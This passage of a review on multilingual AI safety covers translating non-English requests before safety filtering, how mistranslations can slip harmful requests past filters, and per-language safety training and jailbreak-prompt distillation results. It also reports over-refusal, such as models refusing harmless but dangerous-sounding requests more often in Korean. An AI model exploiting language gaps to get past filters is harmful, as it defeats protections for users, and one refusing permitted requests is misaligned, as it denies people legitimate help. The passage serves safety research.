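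In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) measured how often translation changes a model's label. Five models labelled about 4,500 Urdu social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, translated them into English, and labelled them again. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. Posts that a model passed in Urdu but flagged in English made up 2.4% to 9.9% of the total.

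That last figure is an upper limit on the gain from translating first, because some of those posts may have been harmless and only sounded worse in English. Those posts also make up less than a third of each model's changes. The model moved the rest between "hateful" and "offensive", or flagged them in Urdu and passed them in English. The net gain could therefore be small or negative.

The choice of translator also affects the labels. On a sample of 125 posts, the three larger models changed 12% to 15% of their labels when Google Translate translated the posts and 19% to 25% when NLLB did. The models also refused to translate 29 posts, and 23 of those refusals came from GPT-4o. A screening service would have to decide whether to treat a refused translation as a warning.

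Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite earlier studies that found mixed results for translation. Dey and colleagues (2024) got better results in three South Asian languages by translating into English first, while Chan and colleagues (2024) found translation ineffective for posts that mix languages.

What a translation error does depends on which text the model itself reads.

| Error | Filter reads the English, model reads the original | Filter and model both read the English |
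|---|---|---|
| Translation softens the harm | The model receives a harmful request that the filter passed | The model answers a harmless question that nobody asked |
| Translation invents harm | The filter blocks a harmless request | The filter blocks a harmless request |

Suppose a user asks in Bengali how to steal a car, and the question is mistranslated into English as one about warming up a car, the reverse of a mistake in MultiJail. A filter that checks the English will pass it. The filter gives no protection if the model then reads the Bengali, but if the model reads only the English, it will explain how to warm up a car. Giving the filter and the model the same English text is therefore safer, but it makes every ordinary user depend on the translation too.

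Translation is likely to make harmless requests look harmful more often than it hides real harm, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are harmful. If translation hides the harm in 10% of those, five get through the filter. If it makes just 1% of the harmless requests look harmful, the filter wrongly blocks about 100.

Developers of test and training sets can catch some of these errors by translating each item back into English. *CultureGuard* (2025) keeps an item only if the back-translation gets the same safety label as the original English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that a moderation system gave the same verdict on the original and back-translated versions of 98.9% of its image-generation prompts, and that translation had no general tendency to soften or strengthen them. The check misses errors that back-translation undoes, such as slang translated so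 literally that no native speaker would understand it. It also needs an English original, which a live request in Urdu doesn't have.

Translation may preserve harmful text slightly less well than other text. When Aziz and colleagues translated their requests into 22 languages and back into English, the harmful requests resembled their originals less than the harmless ones did for every language. The difference was small, and the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so harm itself may not be the cause.

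The alternative to translation is a filter that screens the original text. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a filter used by the Singapore government that catches local slang a commercial filter missed. It processes roughly 250 to 300 tokens a second on a single ordinary processor. A system that translates first must translate the whole request into English before screening can begin.

### Safety training in each language

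Many researchers have concluded that models need safety training in each language. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety benchmark, argued that some English safety training carries over to other languages, but not enough. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly models prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one, found a weaker preference in lower-resource languages, and used this difference as a training target.

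The usual method is to translate English requests and refusals and train the model on the translations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues instead left each harmful request in English, added an instruction to answer in another language, such as Swahili, and paired it with a standard refusal in that language. They did this for 50 requests and ten answer languages, which gave 500 examples. The table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B, including Deng and colleagues' Self-Defence, in which the model writes and translates its own training examples.

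| Training | Harmful answers, all languages | Harmful answers, low-resource | Correct on English exam | Correct on multilingual exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 25.1% | 61.0% | 47.0% |
| Translated requests and refusals | 1.1% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 25.2% |
| The same, mixed with general examples | 2.7% | 6.9% | 53.0% | 10.1% |
| Self-Defence | 7.9% | 16.4% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| English requests, refusals in each language | 0.2% | 0.1% | 61.0% | 44.2% |

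All the methods reduced harmful answers, but translated training badly damaged Llama's usefulness. The exam questions have four options, so 25.2% is about what guessing would give. A score of 10.1% is well below that, which suggests the model often refused or gave no usable answer. English requests avoided nearly all of this damage.

The two methods performed much more similarly on DeepSeek. Translated training cut its harmful answers from 22.4% to 2.2%, English requests cut them to 0.9%, and both left its multilingual exam score within two points of the original. The large drop in exam score after translated training may therefore be specific to Llama.

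The near-zero rates cover only languages used in training. The model may also have learned to refuse too much, because every training example with an English request ends in a refusal. This might show up on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those that closed models refused twice as often in Korean as in English, but it wouldn't show up on exam questions.

More training data doesn't guarantee a safer model. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers trained three small open models to copy how OpenAI's o1-mini responded to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts, and the models became less safe. Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and optimise a safety instruction added to every request. *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such an instruction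 also gave some protection in languages not used in the optimisation.

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, surveyed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. They found that English dominated the field, that its lead was growing, and that even well-resourced languages such as Chinese got little attention. Few developers reported any safety training in languages other than English. They also warn that refusal training transfers poorly between languages and that machine-translated training data misses harms specific to a culture.

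Lemofouet and colleagues object that this survey and other earlier reviews treated African languages as part of a general "low-resource" group and didn't bring together explanations of why safety training fails to transfer. Swahili and Yoruba may need different remedies, because recognising harm is different from acting on it. In Swahili, where both sets of probes detected the harm, a few dozen examples might be enough to adjust the model's threshold. In Yoruba, the model may first need to understand more of the language.

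Yong, Ermis and colleagues recommend that developers report a model's result in its worst language as well as its average across languages. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in nine languages and 31% in a tenth, its average is only 4%. A developer could lower that average to 3.1% by eliminating every harmful answer in the nine safer languages, without improving the tenth.
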